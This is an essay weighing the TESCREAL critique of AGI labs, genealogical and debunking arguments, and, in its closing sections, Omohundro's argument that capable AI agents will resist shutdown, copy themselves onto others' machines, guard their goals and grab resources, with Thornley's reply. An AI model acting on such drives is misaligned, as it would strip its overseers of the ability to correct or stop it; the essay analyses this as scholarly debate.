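Émile Torres, who hosted the 2024 symposium with Crary, has a more ambitious account of why companies want to build AGI at all. Torres first came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and criticised it, as they told the interviewer in Sirius's *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, then became a longtermist philosopher, and finally turned against the whole milieu. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about language models. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The two coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics for a news site, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

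*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), an article in the journal First Monday, argues that the pursuit of AGI grew out of seven related ideologies that descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Neither Anuja Jaiswal's summary, also called *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), nor the short statement of the thesis on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page includes the Cold War in this history.

### The seven ideologies

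The letters run roughly in the order in which the ideologies appeared.

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to overcome human limits, for example by living indefinitely or becoming far more intelligent.
- **Extropianism:** a largely Californian version of transhumanism from around 1990, whose followers looked forward to endless growth, life in space and new "posthuman" minds.
- **Singularitarianism:** humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon and should try to make that go well.
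- **Cosmism:** humans will merge with their machines and spread through the universe. The modern version takes its name from a group of Russian thinkers who began writing in the nineteenth century.
- **Rationalism:** a community around Eliezer Yudkowsky whose members try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions.
- **Effective altruism:** a community that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good.
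- **Longtermism:** improving the far future is a moral priority.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan's reply in Asterisk, defines the seven TESCREAL terms in much the same way. Five are beliefs and two are communities. Someone can spend years in a community without accepting most of what its leaders believe, so having rationalist friends does not prove that an effective altruist wants to live forever.

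### The steps of the argument

Gebru and Torres's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The seven ideologies share members, organisations and donors.
2. All of them are closely tied to transhumanism, which eugenicists developed.
3. Eugenicists' attitudes survive among their followers, above all the habit of ranking people by intelligence.
4. The followers hope for a utopia that AGI will bring about, and this hope drives the laboratories.
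5. The systems that result harm people now, and talk of "safety" helps companies avoid answering for it.

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists encouraged people with desirable traits to have children and tried to stop "unfit" people from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Its defenders say it has nothing to do with the racism and coercion of the first wave because parents would choose freely. Gebru and Torres doubt this, and treat the TESCREAL bundle as the prime example of second-wave eugenics.

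Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion with a heaven and an apocalypse. Its adherents say that an AGI with the right values could solve humanity's problems and that one without those values would probably kill everybody. Gebru and Torres see these hopes and fears as closely related, because both make AGI the most important thing anyone could work on.

These steps combine claims about history, about who works with and pays whom today, and about why laboratories act as they do. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

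### Descent from eugenics

The historical claim is strongest for transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Huxley wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution, as later transhumanists do. However, Globaia, an educational site that summarises the paper, dates the transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, three decades after the essay. Its founders may have adopted Huxley's word without adopting his programme.

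The claim that these movements descend from eugenics grows weaker toward the end of the acronym. Effective altruists' concern for distant strangers owes most to Singer, and the longtermists' view of time goes back to Sidgwick and Parfit. Huxley's influence reaches these movements mainly through people such as Bostrom, who was a transhumanist before either movement had a name. A link to the Eugenics Society is also not very distinctive. John Maynard Keynes was one of its directors from 1937 to 1944, but people don't explain deficit spending by his ties to eugenics.

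James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). Hughes directs the IEET, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004, so he is defending his own circle. But his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) complicates any simple account of that circle, because it argues that the state should make enhancement safe and available to everyone. He and Sennesh say that critics have grouped very different philosophies together and blamed them on a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They would rather correct the faults of these philosophies and build a futurism for the left. They made this case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), where they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

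The word "conspiracy" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, who rely on published writings, investigative journalism and financial links, and accuse nobody of meeting in secret. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger objection to the label itself, because a critic who uses one name for seven groups can blame all of them for one member's worst remark. Torres still defends the grouping, and in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, describes a single movement that began in the early 1990s and has had enormous influence in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

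*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, also uses genealogy against Gebru and Torres. It traces their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century theological disputes over whether Christians could build the kingdom of God on earth. Even if this is correct, it has no bearing on whether they are right about AI companies.

### Inherited attitudes

The evidence that eugenicists' attitudes have survived is more troubling than the historical link to eugenics. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that he thought Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur in describing how others would hear this. He apologised in 2023, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. His 2002 essay defining existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" as a danger, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although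 he thought this would happen too slowly to matter. Gebru and Torres also point to support within the TESCREAL bundle for Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ.

The concept of AGI may itself inherit ideas from eugenics. Engineers who hope to build a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence need a definition of general intelligence. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper on GPT-4, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took a definition from a 1994 newspaper statement signed by 52 academics. The same statement argued that differences in average IQ between racial groups are real. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which applies Gebru and Torres's argument to anti-Black racism, says that the TESCREAL bundle relies on the first eugenicists' conception of intelligence and that its utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people.

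This is good evidence about some influential men and one unfortunate definition. But Gebru and Torres call the attitudes "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community, and quoting its leaders cannot establish that. A survey of members would be more informative. It would have to separate contempt for disabled or Black people from the view that parents may screen embryos for disease, because many people with no interest in AGI hold that view and would find such contempt repellent.

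*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and AI alignment, reports that some on the ethics side make the broader claim that all alignment concerns are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. This can't be right as history, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who was not a transhumanist, warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose other than the one its makers really wanted.

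### People and money

Gebru and Torres's argument is strongest where it describes the present overlap among the seven labels, most of which fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager, in 2000 founded an institute to create superintelligence, and later started the main rationalist website. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

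The donors are a more mixed group. Jaiswal names eight current and former billionaires, among them Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Gebru and Torres, the eight have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total includes money for opposing causes. Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, has funded research into the dangers of AI, while Andreessen invests in AI companies and thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths.

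Brennan accepts that the two sides have something in common. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agreed on: voting, free criticism of rulers, one law for everyone. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider needs to know this to follow the dispute between them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a creed, as though anyone who held one of the seven views held them all.

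### Gleiberman's account of effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman studies only one of these connections, but in much more detail. In a working paper she wrote as a doctoral student at Antwerp, she argues that effective altruism's leaders and funders wanted to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. In her account, transhumanists first recast their project as a humanitarian effort to save lives and protect vulnerable people, a version she calls "transhumanitarianism". They then embedded it in effective altruism, where it is now called longtermism.

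Gleiberman's best evidence is what members wrote in the movement's early years. She finds that AI and existential risk were part of effective altruism from the start, although journalists often describe effective altruists as people who began with malaria and later drifted towards AI. She also finds that members talked about global poverty to the public and new recruits, and about the transhumanist agenda among themselves. This is far more precise than the claim of a shared origin in the Eugenics Society, because it concerns particular people who knew one another, and historians can check it against the posts she quotes.

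The evidence does not settle the leaders' motives. "Do the most good" is broad enough that one member can decide to buy bednets and another to work on AI, depending on whether they think anyone can influence the far future. A founder who believed in both causes might also have talked mostly about malaria because it is quicker to explain. If poverty had only been a disguise, donors should have lost interest in it once longtermism became respectable, yet since 2020 GiveWell has directed more than a billion dollars to charities, most of which work on health. Even so, someone who joined to fight malaria had some reason to feel misled on learning what the founders considered most important.

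### What drives the laboratories

Gebru and Torres's boldest claim is that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't subscribe to these ideologies or even know of the connection.

There is good evidence for the argument's account of how the laboratories were founded. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Tallinn also invested. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the next. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

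The motives that started the race to build AGI need not be the ones that sustain it. Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to building AGI in 2024, and Liang Wenfeng set the same goal for DeepSeek, which he paid for with profits from a Chinese hedge fund. Neither man came out of effective altruism or the Extropians' mailing list. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial explanation, that companies revived the term AGI in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival human intelligence and later made it central to their marketing. Another possible motive is the belief that technology is the best answer to any social problem. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds this belief in AI executives' statements and connects it with the older "Californian Ideology", a mixture of free-market politics and faith in computers. On that account, longtermism can lead people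 to criticize the race as easily as to support it.

If every effective altruist resigned from the AI laboratories, the companies' investors would still expect a return. Gebru and Torres therefore explain part of how the race to build artificial general intelligence began much better than they explain why it continues.

Yudkowsky is the hardest case for the TESCREAL argument. In 2000 he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building one, because he came to believe that nobody yet knows how to do it without killing everyone. His hopes for the distant future have hardly changed, and he still thinks humans should eventually become something greater.

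Torres replies that the two sides of this quarrel are closely related. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's boosters and doomers to common origins, and on DAIR's page Torres says that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. *Whose Safety?* adds that calls to stop have been temporary, and that fear of an apocalypse makes members of the TESCREAL bundle want to be the first to develop AGI.

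That is a fair description of some founders. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind. The description does not fit Yudkowsky, whose proposed halt has no end date. If the same ideology can lead one man to build AGI quickly and another to try to forbid it, we can predict little about what someone will do from knowing that he holds it. The ideology may still explain why both men are preoccupied with AGI.

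Altman presents the opposite difficulty, since he leads an AI laboratory but has called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". Gebru and Torres can reply that he shares the utopian vision and only dislikes the movement, which seems right. But then neither effective altruism nor its expected-value reasoning helps explain his case.

Torres also supports a moratorium on AGI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan asks how Torres would enforce it without the threat of force, which Torres criticised Yudkowsky for accepting. Brennan also replies at length to Torres's wish to slow or halt technological innovation, pointing out that only half of children used to reach the age of 15 and that 96% do now. The question about enforcement is a good one, but neither it nor the reply about innovation bears on the history.

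### Where expected value comes in

Expected value enters the argument through longtermism, not through any of the historical steps. Torres had already attacked it there in two 2021 essays, *Against Longtermism* in Aeon and *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* in Current Affairs. Torres takes Bostrom's enormous totals of future lives and asks what a believer would refuse to do for their sake. If the end is paradise and the ends justify the means, any act seems permissible.

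Brennan replies that Torres has found almost nobody acting this way. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous. They struggle to say what principle determines where they stop, and Brennan admits that the subject makes everyone uncomfortable. Brennan also suspects that Torres's real target is analytic moral philosophy, whose practitioners routinely invent repugnant cases. This is partly right, but some effective altruists, unlike most philosophers, advise billionaires on what to do with their money.

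In both essays, Torres quotes a passage from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation that connects expected value more directly with the charge of eugenics. Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He reasoned that people in rich countries produce and invent more, so saving them does more for later generations.

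The costs are far from equal. American agencies will approve safety rules that cost around $10 million per life saved, which is 2,500 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The rich person's life would have to matter 2,500 times as much before Beckstead's reasoning justified moving money away from bednets, so his conclusion makes little difference to where a donor should give today. The objection to his reasoning remains, because he makes the urgency of saving someone depend on her usefulness to posterity. First-wave eugenicists also ranked people by their usefulness to posterity. They cared about heredity and wanted to control who had children, and Beckstead proposes nothing like that, but a longtermist who says that everyone counts equally still has to explain why this ranking is acceptable.

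Expected value fits much less well with the claim that utopian hopes drive the race. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's 2003 comparison of the losses from delay and disaster should be in no hurry. Suppose that a technological civilisation could last a billion years. Waiting ten million years to start it would lose 1% of its value. Starting at once would lose the same amount in expectation if the haste added one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

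To get from there to a race to build AGI, she needs a further belief, such as that someone more reckless will build it if she doesn't. Several founders have said something like this. The belief could be false or convenient, and critics should press the founders on it. But it is a claim about what competitors will do, and arguments about eugenics or astronomical numbers don't bear on it.

### Systems with no defined purpose

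Gebru and Torres end with practical advice, the part of the paper that relies least on the history. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems with a well-defined purpose. A company can test a program for reading chest X-rays by running it on X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed and counting its mistakes. It can't design a test like that for a system meant to do whatever anyone asks, because it doesn't know what people will ask. It may also have trained the system on more data than its staff could document, so they can't easily work out where the system is likely to fail.

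Definitions of AGI do not establish which tasks a system can do reliably. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A hospital could not tell from this definition whether to trust such a system with X-rays. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also urges researchers to drop AGI as a goal, citing their disagreement about what AGI is.

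A developer could answer that laptops have no defined purpose either, and that her company tests its general system for particular skills and dangers. Those tests are useful, but they cover only the uses and dangers that someone anticipated. She could also say that a general system is more useful to people than a hundred narrow ones. The question is then how much extra risk that convenience justifies and who bears it.

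Someone could accept the advice without knowing about Galton. Yudkowsky has accepted something close to it. In 2023 he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and the only exception he considered was for systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, and not on internet text.

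## What an idea's history can show about its truth

Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on Galton, so their history of eugenics must have some other purpose. Most readers will take it as a reason to distrust what longtermists believe. The standard reply from philosophers is that a belief's origin alone can't show that the belief is false. They call inferring otherwise the genetic fallacy.

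For example, the first country to ban smoking in public was Nazi Germany, whose scientists were among the first to find that tobacco causes cancer. According to the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), tobacco companies exploited this history when Western countries considered bans much later. The history was accurate, but it didn't change the fact that smoking causes cancer.

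Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach warned against confusing how someone came to think of a theory with how she justifies it. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, explains why the distinction mattered to Reichenbach. He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933, and he wrote in Istanbul while the Nazis were condemning theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". Srinivasan adds that if Reichenbach was right, this history of his distinction has no philosophical interest.

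Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, argues that the genetic fallacy lies in relying on irrelevant facts about origins, and that some practices make their origins relevant. Catholic bishops, for example, claim an authority passed down from the Apostles through an unbroken line, so a historian who found a break in the line would undermine the claim. Greaves and MacAskill claim no such authority for their argument, but some effective altruists say that their priorities are simply what people arrive at by following evidence and reason. That is a claim about how they came to hold their views, so Gleiberman's research into the founders' early writings bears directly on it.

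### Geuss's three kinds of criticism

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a study of the Frankfurt School's methods, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes between criticising a set of beliefs as ideological because of its content, its social function or its origin.

Suppose factory owners believe their workers are naturally lazy. A critic of the belief's content could say that the owners mistake something they caused for a fact of nature. If they pay badly and supervise everyone closely, workers may well do as little as possible, which will then seem to confirm the belief.

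A critic who objects to a belief's function would say that the belief helps keep an unfair arrangement in place. Geuss points out that a belief can do this without justifying the arrangement. For example, workers who think the owners are too powerful to resist will put up with low pay even though they think it unjust.

A critic of the belief's origin might say that the owners hold it only because they are owners. Geuss says a bad history should make people suspicious of a belief and lead them to examine it with more than usual care, but doesn't give them good grounds for rejecting it. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, credit Geuss with the same three categories but describe critics of origins as offering conclusive reasons to reject an ideology, which is more than Geuss allows.

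Geuss does suggest one way to rescue the criticism. Some people may hold a belief only because of a motive they could not admit to themselves. If the owners think workers are lazy only because it eases their consciences about the wages they pay, then once they admit this, they will see that they have no reason to think it. Geuss wonders whether such cases exist.

A billionaire who funds AI safety may like the cause because it flatters him, and he may lose some enthusiasm when he realises this. But he has probably also read arguments that AI is dangerous, and discovering his motives doesn't make those arguments any weaker.

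### Beliefs people would hold anyway

The Greek poet Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks would have believed in humanlike gods whatever the gods were like. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It starts from the observation that something other than the truth explains why people hold a belief, and concludes that their holding it is poor evidence that it is true.

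Suppose you think a restaurant is as likely to be good as bad. A friend who recommends 90% of good restaurants and 30% of bad ones tells you to go. The chance that it is good is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. Then you learn that the owners pay her, and that she recommends every restaurant that pays. Her recommendation is no longer evidence either way, because she would have said the same about a bad restaurant, so the chance returns to 50% rather than falling to zero. If you have eaten there yourself and liked it, learning about the payment should hardly change your estimate.

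Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) makes the same point with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers. The toy is right about half the time, so someone who learns that a belief came from one can conclude that the belief is unjustified, but not that it is false. A critic can infer from a belief's source that the belief is probably false only if the source is usually wrong, and few sources are.

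Klement also identifies the arguments that debunkers can attack most effectively. People who make these arguments infer that a claim is true because its truth would best explain why so many thoughtful people believe it. A critic can offer a better explanation, such as a shared upbringing, which removes this argument for the claim without refuting the claim itself.

Part of the longtermist case is open to this attack. When Greaves and MacAskill report that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1–10%, they treat the experts' belief as evidence. If most of those experts chose the field because they already feared AI, they might give similar figures whether or not the danger was real. A critic would have to find out who the experts were and why they entered the field. Gebru and Torres's research into institutions and donors is useful for that, but the link to Huxley doesn't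 help.

Srinivasan doubts that debunkers can show much more. She imagines a critic who tells her she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers made her one, and that with other teachers she would have believed something else. She replies that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences, which is a better method than believing one's teachers. The critic will say she is assuming feminism is true to call her method better. But he needs to assume her views are unfounded to describe her method as mere indoctrination, so neither has a neutral starting point.

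The debunker's own beliefs can be challenged in the same way. His argument needs a principle about knowledge, such as that people don't know something if they could easily have come to believe the opposite by the same method. Srinivasan observes that a philosopher is much more likely to accept this principle if she trained recently at Oxford.

She thinks some discomfort remains, because anyone who keeps a belief after learning how they came by it has to suppose that their history was lucky. This is often reasonable. People born after Darwin, for example, can know why animals look designed, whereas William Paley died before Darwin was born and lacked that explanation. Such luck is harder to claim in morality, where people who know all the same facts still disagree. A longtermist from Oxford must think that Oxford was a good place to learn about value. Crary must think so too, because she relies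 on Foot, Murdoch and Anscombe, who all taught there.

### Histories that support an idea

Some philosophers tell the history of an idea to defend it. Bernard Williams, whose example of George the chemist Crary's predecessors used against utilitarians, did this for truthfulness in 2002. He imagined a simple community whose members need to share what they know, because each sees only part of what is going on. They need one another to be accurate and sincere. But if everyone values sincerity only as a means, each will lie whenever it benefits them, and the sharing will break down. So they do better if they come to value truthfulness for its own sake. Williams's story is partly fictional, and he uses it to show a need that people still have.

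In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz (2021) uses the term "pragmatic genealogy" for the method of starting with an abstract idea and working out what practical problem it solved. In an earlier article, he discusses the method's main danger, "continuity failure", which occurs when the conditions that made an idea useful no longer hold.

A sympathetic genealogist could try this with expected value. Seventeenth-century mathematicians developed the idea to divide the stakes of unfinished games, and insurers clearly need it. A company that insures 10,000 houses, each with an independent 1% chance of burning down this year, can expect about 100 fires and will almost certainly have between 70 and 130. If it sets its premiums by expected value, with a margin for bad years, it will stay in business. The rule works because the company makes many similar bets, so good and bad luck roughly cancel.

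The foundation that might spend $800,000 on reducing extinction risk by one in ten billion would have to make ten billion such grants before it could expect one of them to make the difference. So the insurers' reason for using expected value, which perhaps also applies to a charity that buys bednets every year, doesn't apply to the grants on which longtermists most depend. The foundation could still be right to make the grant, since it could have other reasons to use expected value.

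*How Far Can Genealogies Affect the Space of Reasons?* argues that supportive genealogies are also ambiguous about what they give people reasons for. That warning seems fair here, because a good reason to have the concept of expected value is not automatically a reason to apply it every time.

### Three conditions for a discrediting history

If a critic wants to weaken a belief by telling its history, she has to establish three things.

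1. The descent is real. People hold the belief today because of the history she describes.
2. They inherited the feature she objects to, along with the rest.
3. The belief has no independent support now.

The paid recommendation meets all three if you haven't eaten at the restaurant, and fails the last if you have.

The expected-utility axioms meet the first condition fairly well, since effective altruists learned them in the form that von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage gave them. Effective altruists did not inherit the Cold War actor's selfishness, since a donor who cares only about strangers can satisfy every axiom. But the completeness axiom, which they did inherit, requires this donor to be able to rank repaying a debt against saving a life, which is close to what Horkheimer, Adorno and Crary object to.

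Some of the axioms have better support than others. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with what she started with and less money. The strength of this argument for transitivity doesn't depend on the Cold War. Completeness is much easier to doubt. The game theorist Robert Aumann questioned it in 1962, a year after Ellsberg had attacked exact probabilities while at RAND. Cold War theorists thus produced both the axioms and some of the best objections to them, so knowing where an argument came from doesn't help anyone decide between the two.

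The claim that future people count equally fails the first condition if its supposed ancestor is RAND or the Eugenics Society, since Sidgwick defended it before either existed. It also does badly on the second, because the feature that Gebru and Torres object to is the ranking of people by their worth, and someone who says that everybody counts equally is refusing to rank them. (Beckstead's ranking of rich and poor lives needs further premises about who is useful to posterity.)

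The claim also has independent support. Parfit imagined a man who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child cuts herself on it a hundred years later. Hardly anyone thinks the delay makes her injury matter less. However, the example doesn't support the other half of the longtermist's premise, that adding more happy people is good, and critics would do better to challenge that half.

A debunking argument could also support longtermism. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have argued that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, whether or not they ought to, but does not explain impartial concern for strangers in the same way. If debunking arguments work, critics can't assume they will always count against impartiality.

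The claim that advanced AI may escape human control has more than one origin. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to it from transhumanism, but Wiener did not. Someone who shares none of the attitudes that Gebru and Torres object to can still think that engineers might lose control of a machine. Whether they might is a question about machines, and researchers can investigate it with arguments and experiments that do not depend on transhumanism.

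None of the three claims meets all the conditions. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what spending on AI safety achieves comes closer, because it rests only on their own judgement. A reader with no other evidence for the figure has good reason to ask what shaped that judgement.

### Climate models and critical theory

If a Cold War history discredits effective altruism, it should also discredit climate modelling, which descends from the Cold War more directly and which these critics presumably accept. In 1946 von Neumann started a project at Princeton, funded by the American military, to forecast the weather by computer, and he hoped that people would eventually learn to control it. Around 1970 RAND had its own climate model, funded by the Pentagon's research agency. The historian Paul Edwards tells much of this story in *A Vast Machine* (2010).

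Climate modelling clearly meets the first condition. A critic of technocracy might say that it also meets the second, because modellers still treat the whole planet as one system for experts to calculate. But it falls far short of the third. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, and instruments have since recorded both. Crary's criticism of longtermists for ranking climate change below AI depends on climate science being right, and von Neumann's part in that science gives her no reason to doubt it.

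Critical theory also has a Cold War history, which is no reason to reject *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. Herbert Marcuse, one of Horkheimer's closest colleagues, worked for American intelligence during the Second World War and then for the State Department until 1951. The American occupation authorities helped pay for the Institute for Social Research's return to Frankfurt under Horkheimer.

The critic can reply that measurements have confirmed the climate models, whereas nothing has confirmed the longtermists' figures. This is a good reply, and it means that history deserves more attention where people have little else to judge by. But she is now relying on the lack of evidence, which she could have discovered without knowing anything about RAND. The history may explain why people believed the figures anyway.

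Buchanan and Levinson raise a more general problem of symmetry. If ideology distorts what everyone in a society believes, a critic who lives there has to explain how she knows it hasn't distorted her criticism. They suggest studying people who saw through the prejudices of their time, such as the first British abolitionists. Buchanan has found that such people often held privileged positions, which let them offend their neighbours at little risk to themselves. If he is right, the wealth and education of many effective altruists are weak evidence that their views are ideological, since people who escape an ideology may also be wealthy and educated.

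### What ideas do

The critics' best answer is that they are not trying to show that longtermists' beliefs are false. Srinivasan defends a tradition of critics who ask which practices an idea sustains and whose power it protects. She reads Nietzsche and Foucault as part of this tradition.

Srinivasan gives the example of the historian Samuel Moyn, who traced the rise of human rights language to the 1970s and suggested that it helped Western states justify intervening abroad while inequality grew. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to change the world. Srinivasan thinks this objection misses Moyn's point, which she takes to be that the language spread partly because powerful people could use it to look just without giving much up.

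Crary's charge that longtermism is ideological cover for AI companies is of this kind. To support it, she has to show that companies use longtermism as cover and that this helps explain why longtermism is so popular. She can do this without denying that AI is dangerous.

A history of this kind can also remind people that they have choices. Feminist campaigners had to persuade people that a husband could rape his wife, because law and custom had defined rape to exclude husbands. Srinivasan calls such efforts "worldmaking", changing the world by changing how people describe it. Similarly, a critic can point out that Bostrom chose a definition of existential risk that leaves out slavery and the world wars, and that donors can choose another.

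This approach limits what critics can conclude, however. Suppose a landlord who wants his tenants out tells them the wiring is dangerous. The tenants may be right about his motive, and may be right to resist him, but they still have to find out whether the wiring is dangerous. Similarly, showing that an AI company profits from talk of catastrophe does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that a foundation should stop paying researchers to prevent one.

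The distant past also becomes much less useful to these critics, because an idea's function in 1955 may not be its function now. This is Queloz's problem of continuity again. A critic who wants to know what expected-value reasoning does today needs to examine current funding and laws. She also needs to explain how the idea's usefulness to powerful people keeps it in circulation, for example by showing that donors fund philosophers whose views suit them.

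Anyone can ask the same question about the critics. The tobacco companies' history of smoking bans was accurate, but its function was to sell cigarettes. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation could similarly use a history that ties fears about AI to eugenics. Gebru and Torres would be appalled, and could fairly answer that they are not responsible for what a company does with their work, but many longtermists could say the same about their own work.

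Geuss saw that a belief with a harmful function is a delusion only if the people who hold it would give it up once they knew about that function. A longtermist who discovers that an AI company has been using her arguments to deflect questions about its workers may well stop letting the company use her name but still think that AI is dangerous.

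## The ideal rational agent in arguments about dangerous AI

One argument that AI is dangerous is based on Cold War decision theory. The researchers who made it used expected utility to predict how a machine would behave, whereas Greaves and MacAskill use it to advise donors. The argument therefore depends on whether capable machines will maximise expected utility, not on whether they should.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, later printed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other people's machines and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He thinks this is true whether engineers build it from neural networks or in some other way. In the paper behind the talk, *The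 Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

### The coherence argument

The argument goes roughly like this.

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will, in some situations, give up things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Very capable agents will not do that.
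3. So very capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. For almost any goal, a maximiser does better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
5. So very capable agents will tend to resist shutdown, protect their goals and acquire resources.

The usual support for the first premise is the "money pump" argument against circular preferences. Suppose a machine prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and £1. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The machine preferred what it received in every trade, but it now has the same apple and three pence less. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one penny. This can't happen to a machine that gives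 each item a fixed score and pays only for a higher-scoring one, because the score would have to rise with every trade and still end where it began.

To support the second premise, Omohundro points to competition. Rivals in a market exploit a firm's inconsistencies, and predators exploit an animal's, but they put pressure only on weaknesses they have found. A machine that can rewrite its own code would look for every weakness and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

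Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He begins by asking why an AI would care that a formalism is popular in textbooks. He answers that many different theorems reach the same conclusion, and that anyone whose choices don't fit expected utility must somewhere be giving up something they want.

The fourth premise is the thesis that Bostrom named "instrumental convergence" in 2012. A chess robot would have reason to stay switched on, to prevent anyone from changing its goal to draughts, and to acquire more computers, because each would help it win more chess games. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A machine might, for instance, give itself a desire for revenge if the change would deter attackers.

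### The missing axiom

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems cited for the first premise and found that none establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive expected utility from axioms about preference and prove nothing about losing money. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses but constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative but applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley also found that Omohundro's own derivation leaves out completeness.

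Completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, is easy to overlook because it seems true of anyone who has to choose. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

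A dealer could try to pump her. She owns the egg and a dollar. He offers her the album for both, and then offers her the egg alone for the album. She has no objection to either trade, but making both would leave her a dollar poorer. Her preferences don't compel her to make both. She can adopt a rule never to accept anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar for the album, she then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects her from every pump of this kind and never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

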